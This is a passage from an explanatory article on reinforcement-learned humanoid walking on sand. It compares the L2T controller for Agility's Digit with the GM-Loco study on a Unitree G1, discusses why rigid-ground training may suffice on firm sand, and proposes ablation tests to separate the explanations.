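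*GM-Loco* is the closest comparison with L2T, because it comes from the same laboratory and Feiyang Wu and Ye Zhao co-wrote it. Kamohara and colleagues added three-dimensional resistive force theory to Isaac Lab, the simulation software Wu's team had used for Digit, and trained a 35-kilogram Unitree G1. They began on hard ground and gradually lowered it, so that the feet had to sink further through simulated sand. They trained a teacher for 20,000 rounds and then a student for another 20,000, rather than training the two together.

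The teacher received the sand's true stiffness, and the student learned to estimate it from a history of its own readings. The researchers then tested the policies in a more detailed simulation that used the material point method, which treats sand as a continuous material that can flow. This is a fairer test than reusing the training simulator.

They compared three policies. One trained on rigid ground. Another trained on simulated sand by ordinary PPO, without estimating stiffness. The third was the student. The table puts the two sand-trained policies together, because they succeeded equally often:

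| Test ground | Commanded speed (m/s) | Trained on rigid ground | Trained on simulated sand |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Simulated basalt grains | 1.0–2.5 | 98% | 100% |
| Simulated sand | 1.0–2.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated poppy seeds | 1.0–2.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Real volleyball court | 0.5–2.5 | similar speed tracking up to 1.0, much worse at 1.5, failed above that | walked or ran at every speed |
| Real basalt grains | 0.5–2.5 | failed at every speed | walked or ran at every speed |

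The simulation poorly predicted where the rigid-ground policy would fail. The policy almost always succeeded on simulated basalt and never on simulated sand, but the real robot crossed sand at low speeds and couldn't cross basalt at all. This is partly because the simulated tests started at 1 metre per second, which left out the slower speeds at which the policy did best on the court. The real basalt was also rougher and less even than the court. The team gives no trial counts for the real walks, so the exact speed at which the policy began to fail is uncertain.

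Kamohara and colleagues call their work the first demonstration of agile humanoid movement on real granular ground. Digit had already walked on sand with L2T and with the Berkeley controller, so the advance is mainly in speed. Their robot ran at 2.5 metres per second on a volleyball court, much faster than either team reported for Digit on sand.

### Which explanation fits L2T?

The best-supported explanation is that Digit walked slowly and the sand was firm. On the volleyball court, at up to 1 metre per second, a G1 trained only on rigid ground did about as well as robots trained on simulated sand, so Digit may not have needed any special ability to do the same. This is uncertain mainly because Digit is heavier than the G1, and because Wu and colleagues don't give Digit's speed on the court or the condition of the sand.

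But low speed can't fully explain how Digit walked on gravel, because the G1 trained on rigid ground fell on basalt even at half a metre per second. Either the gravel on the campus paths was a thin layer over firm ground, or something in L2T's training prepared Digit better.

Training on uneven ground in simulation may have prepared Digit for sand. On stairs and stepping stones, a foot often lands later and lower than it would on flat ground, and a robot without cameras would detect sinking sand in the same way. The G1 probably had no such training, since Kamohara and colleagues leave slopes and wavy ground to future work. This explains the difference between the two robots on loose stones more directly than the other explanations do.

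Varying the friction and pushing the robot may have helped in a similar way. Sand slides under a foot like a floor with little grip, and a sudden drop on one side upsets the balance like a push. A robotic turtle at Yale shows how much randomisation can achieve. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate compliance modeling enables reinforcement learned locomotion gaits for soft robots*, trained it entirely in a rigid-body simulator, although its real legs bend and buckle. They created 12,000 virtual turtles with legs between half and 1.1 times the normal length. The real turtle then walked on gravel, grass and mud, though its movements matched the simulation less closely there than on a hard floor. A leg that sinks 5 centimetres is in effect that much shorter, so varying leg length should help on sand too. But the turtle has four legs, and L2T didn't vary leg length.

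The evidence that the student's memory helps on sand is mixed. A network that takes in past readings can detect soft ground. In *GM-Loco*, the student's estimate of stiffness fell when the robot stepped onto softer sand. When the real robot walked onto a loose pile of sand at half a metre per second, the student kept its feet clear of the surface, while the PPO policy dragged its feet and lost its balance. On uniform sand, though, the PPO policy succeeded as often as the student, so estimating stiffness isn't necessary there. L2T's student never trained on soft ground, so it couldn't have learned to recognise sand. At most, its memory could help it respond to slips and late landings, as it would on stairs.

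Lifting the feet high probably helps too. If the supporting foot sinks 6 centimetres, the whole body drops with it, and the other foot swings 6 centimetres closer to the surface. A robot that lifts its feet 5 centimetres would hit the sand, but one that lifts them 15 would clear it by 9. Policies trained on soft ground learn to step higher on it. The *GM-Loco* student raised its feet about 9 centimetres on stiff ground and up to 16 on soft ground. Luo and colleagues found that controllers trained with simpler contact models lifted the robot's feet too little on foam, and the robot then lost its balance or bent a joint past its limit.

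L2T rewards Digit for lifting its feet to a planned height, measured relative to its body. The height of the step gives the robot some margin on sand, but measuring from the body doesn't correct for sinking, because the body sinks too. The published description doesn't give the planned height, so the size of the margin is unknown.

Compliant joints are the hardest explanation to judge. Digit's leaf springs and slightly yielding motors could soften its landings, which would lower the peak force and, by the SandBot formula, reduce sinking. On the volleyball court, the *GM-Loco* student had lower peak ankle torques than the other two policies, stamped less and kicked up less sand. But that was a result of its training. The stiffer policies also walked on the same sand at moderate speeds, so lower ankle torque helps but is probably not required.

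The soles of Digit's feet could matter too. Agility Robotics' *Designing Robot Footwear* describes a footpad the company developed for Digit with the shoe-sole maker Vibram. A good tread should help more on wet grass than on loose sand, where the grains can slide over one another even if the sole grips well.

Wu and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations separately on sand. They call the result surprising and write that the policy adapts to the new conditions, but crossing the court doesn't show whether Digit changed its gait or walked as usual because the sand was firm enough.

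### When rigid ground is enough

Training on rigid ground is probably enough for a two-legged robot to walk on level, fairly firm sand at up to about 1 metre per second, though it will probably use more energy than necessary. A company that needs a robot to cross an occasional sandy path could reasonably accept the extra energy use to avoid having to simulate sand.

A sand model matters more for running, because harder landings drive the feet deeper and harder push-offs make the grains slide. It also matters in deep, loose sand, where the model has to be accurate. Kamohara and colleagues trained policies with three sand models and tested them on simulated sand 30 centimetres deep with little internal friction. The policy trained with three-dimensional resistive force theory crossed it in 85% of attempts, compared with 3% for one trained with an older two-dimensional version plus ordinary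 friction and 8% for one trained with the contact model of Luo and colleagues. All three had succeeded every time when walking in circles on easier ground. The team attributes the difference to the sideways forces, which the two simpler models calculate crudely.

Sandy slopes should be harder still, though none of these humanoid teams has tested them. A pile of dry grains slides if it gets too steep. In measurements by Li, Zhang and Goldman, the limit was 25 degrees for loosely packed glass beads and 36 degrees for loosely packed poppy seeds. On a slope close to that limit, a small push from a foot could start the surface sliding. The slopes in L2T's simulator were rigid, so they never gave way underfoot.

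There is less reason to switch to one of these sand models for mud, because they leave out the stickiness of wet ground. The Berkeley team's Digit crossed muddy trails after training on rigid ground, so for now there is better evidence for that approach on mud than for resistive force theory.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Wu's team could settle much of this with an experiment on the existing robot. They would retrain the full L2T controller and train versions that each leave out one ingredient: the random friction and pushes, the student's memory, or the stairs and other uneven ground. They would also train a version on simulated sand to show how much better Digit could do.

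The effect of foot height would need a separate test, because Wu's team needed the foot-height reward to train a robust policy on uneven ground, and removing it would make the controller worse before it reached the sand. A cleaner test would compare two controllers trained only on level ground, one that takes low steps and one that takes high steps. Changing the motor gains would test some of the effect of compliance, but not the part due to the springs, which would have to stay.

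Each controller would then cross the same bed of sand at several speeds. Before every attempt, someone would rake the sand and press a flat plate into it to measure its stiffness, the only measurement resistive force theory needs. The team would repeat the test with the sand packed loosely and firmly. With twenty attempts per condition, a difference as large as 19 successes against 12 would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Training each version three times would reduce the risk that one unusually good or bad network skews the comparison.

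If every version crossed firm sand at low speed, and they differed only on loose sand or at higher speeds, the firmness of the court's sand would explain most of Digit's success. If the version trained without stairs fell even on firm sand, practice on uneven ground would be the better explanation.
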